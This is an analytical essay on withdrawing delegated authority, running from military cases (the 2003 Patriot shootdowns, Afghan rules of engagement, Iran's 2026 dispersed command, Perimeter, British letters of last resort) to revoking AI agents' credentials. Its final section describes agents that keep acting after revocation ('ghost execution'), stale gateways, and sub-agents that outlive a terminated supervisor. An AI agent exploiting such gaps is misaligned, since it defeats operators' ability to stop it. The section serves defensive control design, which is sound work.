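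Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's computer classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado did not answer an electronic identification query, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not detect. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about nearby aircraft. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

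As on the *Vincennes*, the soldiers fired under their authority to defend themselves. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found they had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". Commanders then ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired.

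| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing fires | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Nothing fires | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April a false missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference, appeared on the radars of a Patriot battalion near Karbala. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found an F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

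The standby order had stopped the system from firing but left it in automatic mode. Whoever restored its ability to fire therefore also decided to shoot, even if he thought another step remained. The *Vincennes* had carried a gun in a similar condition, with its automatic anti-aircraft mode on and "hold fire" set. This kind of hold stops the weapon well enough, but lifting it is dangerous if no one checks what the weapon will do next.

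Official accounts of the second shootdown differ from Hawley's. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile and made one another more confident, and that the centre had then ordered two missiles launched, which would make the launch deliberate. Riggs's sources support Hawley's version, in which an order to prepare the launchers set off an automatic launch. They also told him that the crew could have checked whether the target was flying as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone did. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

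Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in White's flight. Riggs reports that its officers had orders to launch, but their distance gave them extra time to examine the data, and they held their fire.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then withdrew all the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

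The restriction was easier to defend because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine missile engagements amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system recognised every missile but mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms along with nine true ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would concern a friendly aircraft. After Iraq fired its last missile, every alarm would be false, but nobody in the battalion could know it was the last. The Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control, which would let them question an alarm while keeping the ability to respond to a real missile.

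### Afghanistan, 2009 and 2010

The Patriot restriction applied to a few dozen batteries, whereas commanders in Afghanistan had to change the habits of a force of about 100,000 people from dozens of countries. After air strikes that killed many civilians, General David McKiernan tightened the rules in 2008, and his successor, General Stanley McChrystal, tightened them further in July 2009. McChrystal warned that troops could win their firefights but lose the war by turning the population against them. His directive told leaders to limit air strikes and artillery fire on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be, and allowed such fire only under conditions that the published version omits. Troops could still use it in self-defence if they had no other option.

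The UN mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians killed by each side. The table sets its figures beside approximate American losses.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, killed in air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| American troops killed | about 155 | about 315 | about 500 |

Civilian deaths caused by the government's side fell by almost half in two years, although many more foreign troops arrived. Total civilian deaths still rose because insurgents killed more people. McChrystal's directive probably contributed to the fall, but McKiernan's earlier orders were already in force, and half of 2009 had passed before McChrystal issued his.

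American deaths roughly tripled, and critics blamed the directive. But the number of American troops also roughly tripled, so the risk to each soldier changed much less. Many of the new troops went to the most violent provinces, where roadside bombs caused a large share of the deaths, and a rule about air strikes has little effect on roadside bombs. The yearly totals can't show whether the directive led to deaths in particular firefights.

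Tighter rules of engagement may also have saved some soldiers' lives. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra et al., 2010) found that a typical incident in which international forces harmed two civilians led to about six additional attacks in the same district over the next six weeks. If that is right, a unit that holds back under fire faces added danger immediately but protects other soldiers later, and those soldiers never find out that they benefited.

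The best-known complaint concerns an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009. In *Rules of Engagement*, Amore (2013) describes how First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, surrounded by enemy fire, radioed for artillery and gave the enemy's coordinates, but commanders at the operations centre refused. Johnson was one of five Americans who died as a result of the battle. Amore considers the request lawful and blames the rules of engagement and a misapplication of the law of armed conflict. A military investigation blamed negligent leadership at the operations centre. These explanations can both be true, because McChrystal had allowed an exception for troops with no other way to defend themselves, but a cautious or inattentive officer far from the fighting could still refuse their requests.

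Troops complained more generally that each headquarters added restrictions of its own. Suppose a general forbids artillery fire within 100 metres of a house, and each of the four levels of command below him increases the distance it is given by a quarter to be safe. The limit that reaches the soldier is 244 metres, and the forbidden area around each house is about six times what the general intended. Each officer has acted reasonably, but the general may not know the limit has grown.

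General David Petraeus took over in July 2010 and issued a revised directive in August. He kept the main limits on air strikes and artillery and stressed the troops' right to defend themselves. His biggest change was to bar subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Civilian deaths from air attacks halved that year, which suggests that the revision did not undo the earlier gains, though it was in force for only the last five months.

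### Whether loosening spreads faster than tightening

Orders that tighten the rules of engagement are probably more likely to fail than orders that loosen them. A unit that misses an order widening its authority loses something useful and will probably find out. If it misses a restriction, it carries on as before, and nobody may notice until it kills someone. Loosening the rules also tends to make a soldier's immediate job easier, while tightening them requires him to accept more risk.

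Israel's reported orders of 2023 seem to be an example of changing a deployed force's rules of engagement. The New York Times (2024), in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, reported that within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October, the military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians each, even against ordinary fighters. In earlier conflicts, officers were not allowed to risk any civilians in many such strikes. The military later tightened the rules in stages. From early November, officers needed special permission to risk more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter, and by late January they needed it for nearly all deadly strikes except those on the most senior commanders. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that it had followed the law.

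The timing of Israeli leaders' decisions explains most of why loosening the rules of engagement took an afternoon and tightening them took almost four months. The difference does not show that officers were slower to obey the stricter orders once they had them.

In Afghanistan, commanders added to the restrictions as they passed them down, and Petraeus had to order them to stop. American procedure encourages this, because any commander can tighten the rules but only a superior can relax them. The Patriot crews became more careful without being ordered to. Riggs's sources told him that on the day after White's death, the battery involved had no contact with its headquarters when its radar showed 15 incoming missiles at once. The crew had the authority to fire but did not, because its officers no longer trusted the system. Restrictions can also last for years. Hawley wrote in 2017, 14 years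 after the invasion of Iraq, that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

These cases do not settle the question, because they come from different forces and do not separate the time leaders took to decide from the time their orders took to spread. A fair test would follow one force as its leaders changed the same rule in both directions and record when each unit began to comply.

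Whether a change loosens or tightens the rules may matter less than what the crews have just been through. The attack on the *Stark* gave captains in the Gulf a vivid reason to fire early, and White's death gave Patriot crews a reason to wait. If this pattern is general, crews need the most training for changes that go against the lesson of the latest disaster. In the Gulf in 1988, that would have meant training crews who feared another *Stark* to expect airliners.

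## Authority designed to outlast its commanders

Each rule change described so far came from a living commander whose officers accepted his right to give orders. States also have to plan for losing such commanders, so that an enemy gains less by killing them. American nuclear pre-delegation was one such plan. A force meant to keep fighting without its leaders needs orders, weapons and named successors before the attack.

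The preparations that keep such a force fighting also make it hard to stop. Its officers have learned to treat silence from the capital as a reason to carry on. They have to suspect any order to stop, because it might come from the enemy or from a leader the enemy has captured. If the people who issued the instructions are dead, the survivors may disagree about who can cancel them. Iran faced all of these problems in 2026.

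### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards) is a military force separate from the regular army. It controls the country's ballistic missiles and answers to the supreme leader, not the president. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) traces its "mosaic" doctrine to General Mohammad Jafari, who introduced it in 2005. The researcher Kasra Aarabi says the Guards developed the doctrine after watching Iraq's army collapse during the American invasion of 2003 (Reuters, in Aaj News, *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say*, 2026). Jafari later headed the Guards and split them into 31 commands that could each function if the others were destroyed, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*.

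The doctrine was mainly a plan for resisting a land invasion. Each province would have its own commanders and supplies, and its units would ambush the invaders with help from the Basij, a volunteer militia. A commander who kept fighting a day too long in his own province would do limited damage. The same independence is much more dangerous when the commander has missiles and drones that can reach neighbouring countries.

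In June 2025, Israel killed many Iranian commanders at the start of a 12-day war, and Iran's missile fire became less coordinated as the war went on. Carvalho and Rego argue that Iran did not fully implement the mosaic doctrine until the next war. By then the Guards had passed authority far down the ranks, and mid-ranking officers could attack neighbouring states. Reza Talaeinik, the deputy defence minister, said on television on 3 March 2026 that each figure in the command structure had named successors stretching three ranks down.

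Suppose this means three successors for every post, and that each person has an even chance of being killed. The chance of losing a commander and all three successors is one in 16, so about two of the 31 provincial commands would have nobody in charge. But 124 people might now hold the authority, and anyone withdrawing it has to reach whoever is in command of each province that day. A successor who takes over in the middle of a battle may have the original instructions but not know about a later restriction.

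### The president's order

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Institute for the Study of War reported in its *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026) that it was unclear who was ruling the country. The strikes had also killed the head of the Revolutionary Guards, and Ahmad Vahidi took his place. A council made up of President Masoud Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, and a cleric took over the supreme leader's duties.

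Iranian drones soon hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. On 1 March Al Jazeera pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, to explain. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." He called the military units "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were acting on general instructions given to them in advance. He also said the government had already told the forces to be careful about their targets.

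There was good evidence of disruption that day. The institute's evening report of 1 March cites unnamed sources who told anti-government media that commanders were having trouble passing on orders, and that some personnel had stopped reporting to their bases because they feared air strikes. Iran had launched at least 20 barrages at Israel on 28 February but only about four in the following 24 hours. The institute thought destroyed launchers could explain part of the drop.

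On 6 March the council decided that the armed forces should stop attacking neighbouring countries unless Iran was attacked from their territory. Pezeshkian announced this in a video message the next day and apologised to the neighbours. He said the forces had been acting with a kind of "fire at will" authority (Iran International, *Iran is no longer Middle East bully, Trump says*, 2026). *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that he attributed the earlier strikes to a breakdown in command.

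Mohseni-Ejei, who sat on the same council, publicly contradicted him within hours, writing that the enemy was using the territory of some countries in the region against Iran and that "intense attacks on these targets will continue". *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) also reports that Ali Larijani, a senior security official, insisted later that day that Iran's leaders had no disagreements.

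The exception in the council's order made the contradiction possible. The United States had bases in several of the neighbouring countries, so an officer could decide that attacks were coming from those countries and keep firing at them. Less than two hours after Iran International reported the reaction to the apology, it carried a statement by the Guards that they had struck Al Dhafra, an air base in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that hosts American forces. The strike may have come before the apology, but the Guards chose to announce it afterwards.

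The exception can't explain every attack, though. The institute's morning report of 7 March lists an attack on Dubai's international airport, but its count starts the previous afternoon and so includes some fire from before the president spoke. The institute's report of 11 March is stronger evidence. The UAE intercepted 39 drones that day, and another drone set fire to fuel tanks at the Omani port of Salalah. Iran had probably aimed at the same tanks on 3 March. Attacking them twice suggests that the target was chosen deliberately, but a local commander could also have been working from a list he received before the war.

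### The first days of the ceasefire

President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on the evening of 7 April, Washington time. About two hours later, Iranian state television read out an order from the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026), relaying a CNN report, quotes the statement as telling "all military branches" to follow the order.

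Iran had warned that news of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, suggested that Iran find a carrier pigeon for its troops in remote places, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). At least one American B-52 bomber returned to its base in England with weapons still under its wings, apparently because its mission had been cancelled.

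Iranian fire continued through the first day. Kuwait reported at least 28 drones from eight in the morning, according to Arab News' *UAE, Kuwait face Iranian missile barrage hours after truce takes effect* (2026). Iran International had posted the ceasefire order nearly four hours earlier. A drone launched from Iran's coast can reach Kuwait in an hour or two, so most of these probably took off after the broadcast.

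In *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026) of JINSA, a pro-Israel think tank in Washington, count 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April after the ceasefire began, and 14 drones on 9 April. By their figures, Iran had fired about 7,400 missiles and drones since the war began, or about 180 a day. The 8 April total was therefore not far below the war's daily average, although that average includes much heavier fire at the start.

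Israel also carried out more strikes before it paused. Iranian state media said American and Israeli forces had bombed an oil refinery on Lavan Island during the truce. Kyiv Post's *Iran Ceasefire Under Strain as Gulf Attacks Continue, US Says Objectives Achieved* notes that nobody could verify this, and that the UAE and Kuwait reported attacks some hours later. So some of the fire may have been retaliation rather than slow compliance with the ceasefire order.

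Bloomberg Government's *Can the US, Iran Agree to a Durable End to the War?* (2026) reports that the truce appeared to be largely holding by 9 April. ACLED's *United behind ceasefire even divisions loom Gulf countries navigate US Iran talks* calls the attacks of 8 April a last spasm of violence. If the broadcast marks the decision to stop, the revocation window lasted one to two days.

| Date, 2026 | Orders and statements | Iranian fire |
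|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Air strikes kill the supreme leader and the head of the Guards | At least 20 barrages at Israel |
| 1 March | Araghchi says units are following general instructions | About four barrages at Israel in 24 hours |
| 6–7 March | Council decides to spare neighbours. The president announces it and the judiciary chief contradicts him | Attacks on the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain |
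| 8–11 March | Mojtaba Khamenei becomes supreme leader | 39 drones intercepted over the UAE on 11 March, fuel tanks burning in Oman |
| 7–8 April | State television reads the supreme leader's order to cease fire | 155 missiles and drones after the truce began |
| 9 April | Truce largely holding | 14 drones at Bahrain and Kuwait |

### Unable or unwilling

When units keep firing after a stop order, their leaders may be unable to stop them, or the commanders they obey may not want them to stop. These problems need different remedies, because better radios will not help if the commanders want to keep firing.

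The case for inability rests on Araghchi's statement, the reports of disrupted communications, and a doctrine designed to let units fight alone. On 4 March, Aarabi, who works for an American group opposed to Iran's government, suggested that increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets might be a sign that the command structure was starting to fail. Reuters, which quoted him, cautioned that the attacks might also have been a deliberate strategy.

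Isolation could plausibly explain a few days of fire, but not several weeks. A courier can drive from Tehran to any Iranian province in two or three days, and President Pezeshkian had made his announcement to the whole country on video. Yet on 28 March Iran International (2026), an opposition outlet citing anonymous sources, reported that he was criticising the Guards for continuing to attack neighbours. That complaint makes sense only if he thought the Guards could stop.

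Several sources place Vahidi and the Guards at the centre of these decisions. Six people who know the Guards well told Reuters in early March that the Guards were involved in every big decision, and a security official said Vahidi attended every high-ranking meeting. In GIS Reports' *Inside Iran’s fragmented decision-making structure*, the historian Amatzia Baram writes that Vahidi ordered the attacks on the Gulf states, severely reprimanded Pezeshkian for the apology, and then resumed the attacks, though Baram gives no source for the reprimand. The institute's report of 10 August repeats a claim from anti-government media that Pezeshkian accused Vahidi and another general of escalating the strikes "unilaterally".

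The best evidence comes from comparing two orders, one given in March and one in April. The president's March order to spare the neighbours had little visible effect after four days. The supreme leader's April order to stop firing altogether reduced the fire by about 90% between the first day and the second. By then the command system had been under bombardment for another month, so if damaged communications were the main obstacle, the April order should have been less effective.

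This comparison is imperfect because the bombing of Iran also stopped in April. Commanders could then use radios and send messengers with less fear of being found and killed, and their men could see that the enemy had stopped, which made the order easier to believe. In March, Pezeshkian was asking them to hold back while American aircraft were still attacking. The Guards may also have repaired some of their communications between the two orders.

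Even so, unwillingness is a better explanation than inability for why the attacks continued in March. Pezeshkian may have been unable to stop them, but that was because the Guards did not take orders from him. The commanders they did obey probably could have stopped most of the fire and chose not to.

The evidence for 8 April is more evenly balanced. Cicurel and colleagues think the fire probably reflected both damaged command and deliberate pressure on the coming talks, but daily totals are too coarse to separate the two. If slow communication was the cause, the last launches should have come from the most isolated units, whereas deliberate fire would have come from units in good contact with headquarters. Testing this would require launch times and locations for each unit.

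The Guards accepted an unwelcome ceasefire at the end of the Iran-Iraq War, which counts against the idea that they are too fanatical to stop. They did not protest when Ayatollah Khomeini agreed to it in 1988, and Baram writes that their own leaders had suggested it. Mohsen Rezaee, their commander at the time, had opposed a ceasefire in 1982 but advised Khomeini to end the war six years later.

The 1988 ceasefire is weaker evidence about whether the mosaic design can be stopped. Khomeini was alive and his authority was undisputed, the Guards' commanders agreed with him, and the split into provincial commands was about two decades away. Iran had also accepted the UN's terms a month before the ceasefire took effect, which left time to pass the order down. In April 2026, as in 1988, the order came in the supreme leader's name and the Guards' leaders went along with it, two advantages Pezeshkian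 had lacked in March.

### When lost control is a useful claim

Iranian officials had reasons to exaggerate how little they controlled. By blaming isolated units, Araghchi could avoid a complete break with Oman while the attacks kept up the pressure on Gulf governments. An enemy may also be more cautious if it thinks nobody can call off the retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear threats can work better when the threatener doesn't fully control the outcome.

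Araghchi claimed the opposite on the second day of the war, the same day as his Al Jazeera interview, saying that the mosaic defence "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end". Both statements could be true if units fought alone but stayed ready to obey a final order from the top. But a government that can decide when a war ends has some responsibility for attacks it allows to continue.

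Ezzatollah Zarghami, a former head of Iran's state broadcaster, denied that the armed forces had fired at will, since admitting it would make them look undisciplined. Iran's UN mission said, without evidence, that American electronic defences might have diverted weapons onto non-military sites. American officials had reason to describe Iran's command as broken, because breaking it was one of their aims.

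A neighbour under attack can judge a government's claim to have lost control by whether the government acts to regain it. The government could name the unit responsible, dismiss its commander or publish the order the unit failed to follow. Pezeshkian did publicise his order, but his colleague on the council undercut it the same day.

The question returned when fighting resumed in the summer. In *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran*, Hilotin (2026) writes that Araghchi met officials in Oman on 11 July to discuss regional stability, and that reports of Iranian strikes on Oman followed within a day. In August the supreme leader ordered the armed forces to finish merging their two highest headquarters. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the aim was to help military leaders make decisions faster.

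A single headquarters might also make authority easier to withdraw, if the people running it want to. But Iran's leaders did not narrow the advance instructions. In the autumn, Mojtaba Khamenei told army commanders to meet any possible threat with an immediate response "without geographical restrictions", according to APA's *Iran's Supreme Leader instructs army to respond to new threats* (2026). Officers who lose contact under that instruction would have even more room to choose their targets.

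### Perimeter

Soviet nuclear planners had the same fear of losing their leaders, but they put more conditions on the transfer of authority. Their system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. It is often called the "dead hand", which wrongly suggests that it would fire by itself. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on it.

By his account, Perimeter was normally dormant, and the top leadership had to switch it on during a crisis. Once active, it monitored sensors for the tremors, radiation and pressure changes of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any, it checked whether it still had links to the General Staff. Launch authority passed to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker only if those links were dead. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch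 orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

Requiring both signs of explosions and silence from commanders protects against accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a crisis the communication links fail by chance one time in 100 and the sensors give a false reading one time in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide one time in 100,000. A large earthquake might cause both at once, which is a good reason to measure radiation as well as tremors.

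In a war like Iran's, if conventional air strikes had killed the Soviet leaders and cut every link, Perimeter's officers would still have had no authority to launch, because one of the conditions, a nuclear explosion, would not have been met.

Before the authority passed to the bunker, leaders could withdraw it by switching the system off again or by staying in contact. The officers in the bunker had no authority to launch as long as the General Staff's link worked. In some accounts, the system would also switch itself off if the link survived and no further signs of attack appeared for a set period, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour.

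After the transfer, the only check was the duty officers' judgement, and it is unclear how much freedom they had to refuse. Nobody could recall the command rockets once they had broadcast their orders. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but military leaders rejected it.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. Without it, a leader who saw a doubtful radar warning might feel he had to launch before he died. With it, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument, but it depends on leaders living long enough to switch the system off after the crisis, and remembering to do so. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed.

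### Letters of last resort

One of Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines is always on patrol, and each carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe. The letter tells the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government and killed the prime minister and the deputies chosen to decide instead. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

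Each new prime minister writes four identical letters soon after taking office, and officials destroy the old ones unopened. In port, this withdraws the old instruction simply and completely, because the letter is gone and nobody aboard has read it. But nobody can deliver a letter to a submarine hiding in the Atlantic, so the one on patrol presumably carries the previous prime minister's letter until it returns. Patrols have traditionally lasted about three months, and some recent ones have lasted more than six. Liz Truss was prime minister for 49 days in 2022, so a submarine that sailed just before she took office could have returned after she left without ever carrying her instructions.

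A new prime minister could in principle radio the captain to disregard the old letter. A submerged submarine can receive such a message, but it avoids transmitting because that could reveal its position, so London would not get confirmation that the captain had received it. While the government survives, the captain takes orders from London and the letter stays in the safe, so the old letter would matter only if an attack destroyed the government before the submarine returned.

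Before opening the safe, a captain who loses contact works through a series of secret checks meant to establish whether the British state has stopped functioning. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is useful because the station's signal does not depend on the navy's communications and would be hard for an enemy to imitate convincingly for long. The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had no comparable way to find out whether war had begun.

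If the checks fail, the captain opens the letter. British submarines do not need a code from London to launch, so the crew can fire on its own, though several people aboard must act together to do it. A prime minister therefore has to rely on the crew's obedience to prevent retaliation as well as to carry it out.

A letter that forbids retaliation serves as an order to hold fire even if its sender is dead and the radio has failed. Iran's leaders could have used their general instructions in the same way, by listing the countries that units must never attack and naming a broadcast that would end the units' authority. The text of those instructions is secret, so the leaders may have done this and commanders may have ignored it.

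## Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions in software

An AI agent usually reads mail, edits files and makes payments through services that other people run, and a service can demand a valid credential before it carries out a request. Cancelling the credential can therefore remove both the agent's authority and its ability to act, even if the agent does not cooperate. By contrast, a submarine captain who has lost contact with London decides whether to follow an old instruction, and has working missiles either way. Cancelling an agent's credential works only if every service that accepted it stops accepting it, and an old permission can survive in several places.

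### How an agent gets and uses permission

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it, and sends it to a named recipient. Such an assistant would typically get its permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing their password.

1. The user sees a screen listing what the assistant wants to do, such as read a folder and send mail, and approves it.
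2. An authorisation server, usually run by the account's provider, issues an access token. This is a credential that stands for the permitted actions and has an expiry time.
3. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The service that holds the records either queries the server that issued the token or checks the server's digital signature and the expiry time itself.
4. The assistant obtains a narrower token for the reviewing agent, which may then read the draft but not send it.

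Software can stop authority from growing as it passes down a chain of agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design for agent credentials in which an agent can pass on only the services and actions it already has, and for no longer than it has them.

An agent's authority can still grow without anyone granting more of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains tools for e-mail, files or payments. It recommends a new approval after each such change. It also lists many more reasons to revoke an agent's credentials than apply to a departing employee. These include a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, an odd pattern of calls, tampering with the agent's memory, and the end of the task.

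Systems can easily fail to withdraw an agent's permissions when its task ends. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp use the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps acting on a valid token after its task has ended. They attribute this to systems that check authority at the start of a session and not at each action. This mattered less when people did the work, because a person who loses authority halfway through a task usually stops.

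### Where a revoked credential survives

Checking every request with the issuer takes time, so many systems put gateways in front of their tools and have each gateway store a record of which agents have permission. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a gateway's record is out of date. They set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent revocations to two relay servers, which each passed them on to four gateways. They then blocked the link between one relay and its gateways and left everything else working.

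The relay acknowledged each revocation and stored it, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. Of the 225 calls, 112 were assigned to the relay's four gateways, which still accepted all of them, and every accepted call created a file or a database record. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

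Just under half of the calls got through because of how the researchers divided the gateways, so the figure does not estimate how often such faults occur in practice. But the test shows that an acknowledgement from a relay may not mean that every gateway has received the revocation. Similarly, Malinovsky could not have learned from a receipt sent by Pliyev's headquarters in Cuba whether the rocket crews knew about his ban. Keycloak also did not resend the message, because it treated it as delivered. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only after every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases has found no new effects over a set period.

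They also tested this with a live agent running on a small 2025 model. They revoked its permission after its first tool call, in 20 runs with working gateways and 20 with the fault. With working gateways, the agent made 31 calls after the revocation, and all of them failed. With the fault, it made 344 calls after the revocation, which produced 145 changes to files and databases.

A token can also keep working after the permission it grants is revoked. Some tokens contain everything a service needs to check them, including the issuer's signature, so the service does not have to contact anyone. The signature remains valid after a revocation, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revoking such a token as extremely hard or even impossible. In some designs, the holder can also make narrower tokens for other agents while offline,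 without the issuer's knowledge. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, calls revocation down such a chain of tokens "largely unsolved".

Tokens can also be copied, and an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. *The Revocation Horizon* describes a case involving Context.ai, which made an AI office assistant. In February 2026, a Context.ai employee downloaded a game cheat that contained password-stealing software, and the thieves got tokens that users had granted the assistant. One user worked at the web hosting company Vercel and had clicked "Allow All" on the consent screen. In April, Vercel disclosed that an attacker had used the stolen tokens to enter its Google Workspace as that employee.

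The stolen access lasted about two months because nobody cancelled it and it had no expiry date. The case is therefore evidence about missing expiry dates and overly broad consent, not about how well a revocation would have worked. *Agent Authenticator* addresses the copying by keeping each agent's key in secure hardware that is meant never to release it. Cancelling the agent's session at the identity provider then destroys the key.

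Sub-agents can keep using a permission after it is withdrawn, even when nobody has stolen a token. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when an operator terminates a supervising agent, the agents it launched may keep running unseen. These agents have their own tokens, which may stay valid after the supervisor's token is cancelled. Queued jobs can also outlast a token, as in Zhu and Wang's earlier example.

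### Three ways to withdraw a permission

A service can query a central authority before every action. The delay is then roughly the time a message takes to go there and back. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports a test on Google Cloud in which a simulated attacker logged in to a decoy server. The decoy raised an alarm, and a central gateway cut the attacker off, refusing its still-valid token 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single laboratory observation, but the speed is impressive because the 303 milliseconds include detecting the intruder and deciding to act. Both steps were automatic, and a login to a decoy is unusually clear evidence of an intrusion.

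Even a central check leaves a small gap, because a request and a revocation can cross in transit. A network failure is a harder problem, because the service must then refuse everyone or trust everyone. Bucci and colleagues say most systems choose trust. They recommend refusal by default, with deliberate exceptions for emergency access and for systems where stopping is more dangerous than continuing. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure. The design classifies actions by their consequences, and the software that carries them out refuses the high-consequence ones if it can't get fresh revocation data.

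Another method is to publish each revocation to the services that need it, as the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework does in close to real time. Services then don't have to send a query for each action, but if a notice is lost, the old permission stays in force and the loss may leave no trace, as with the blocked relay. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* therefore requires a limit on how long a service may rely on stored revocation data.

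The remaining method is expiry. Each credential lasts only minutes, and the issuer refuses to renew it after a revocation.

| | Central check at every action | Published revocations | Short-lived credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay when the network works | Usually under a second | The time to reach every gateway | Up to the credential's lifetime |
| When the network fails | The service must refuse everyone or trust everyone | The old permission continues, perhaps unnoticed | The permission ends at expiry, for honest agents too |
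| Main cost | A query for every action, and dependence on one authority | Every gateway has to subscribe and confirm | Constant renewal |

A published revocation is like a military recall, and a short-lived credential is like the bombers' turn-back line. A system can use both. The revocation notice usually arrives within seconds, and the credential's expiry limits the damage if the notice is late or lost.

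### The heartbeat bound

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way to give many agents very short-lived permissions without constantly issuing new tokens. Every few seconds, a parent agent signs a small message called a heartbeat and sends it to its sub-agents. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the two together. The service checks both signatures, checks that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old. The service can do this offline because it needs only a clock and a copy of the parent's public key.

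An operator withdraws the permission by stopping the parent. The heartbeats then end, and every agent below soon fails the check without being sent a message. These sub-agents lose their authority when they lose contact with the parent, whereas Admiral Felt's subordinates in the Pacific gained nuclear authority when they lost contact with him.

Deochake proves a limit on how long a sub-agent can keep acting after the parent stops:

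window ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

The maximum heartbeat age is how old a heartbeat can be and still be accepted by a service. It is much shorter than the lifetime of the sub-agent's token, which can be 24 hours. The interval appears because services count age in whole intervals, and rounding can add almost one more interval. The clock error appears because a service with a slow clock treats a heartbeat as newer than it is.

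Suppose a service accepts heartbeats up to 60 seconds old, the parent sends one every 10 seconds, and the service's clock may run up to 2 seconds slow. The agent could then keep acting for at most 60 + 10 + 2 = 72 seconds after its permissions are withdrawn. At 100 calls a second, it could make 7,200 calls. The maximum heartbeat age has the largest effect on this total. Reducing it to 20 seconds would prevent 4,000 calls, while sending heartbeats twice as often would prevent 500.

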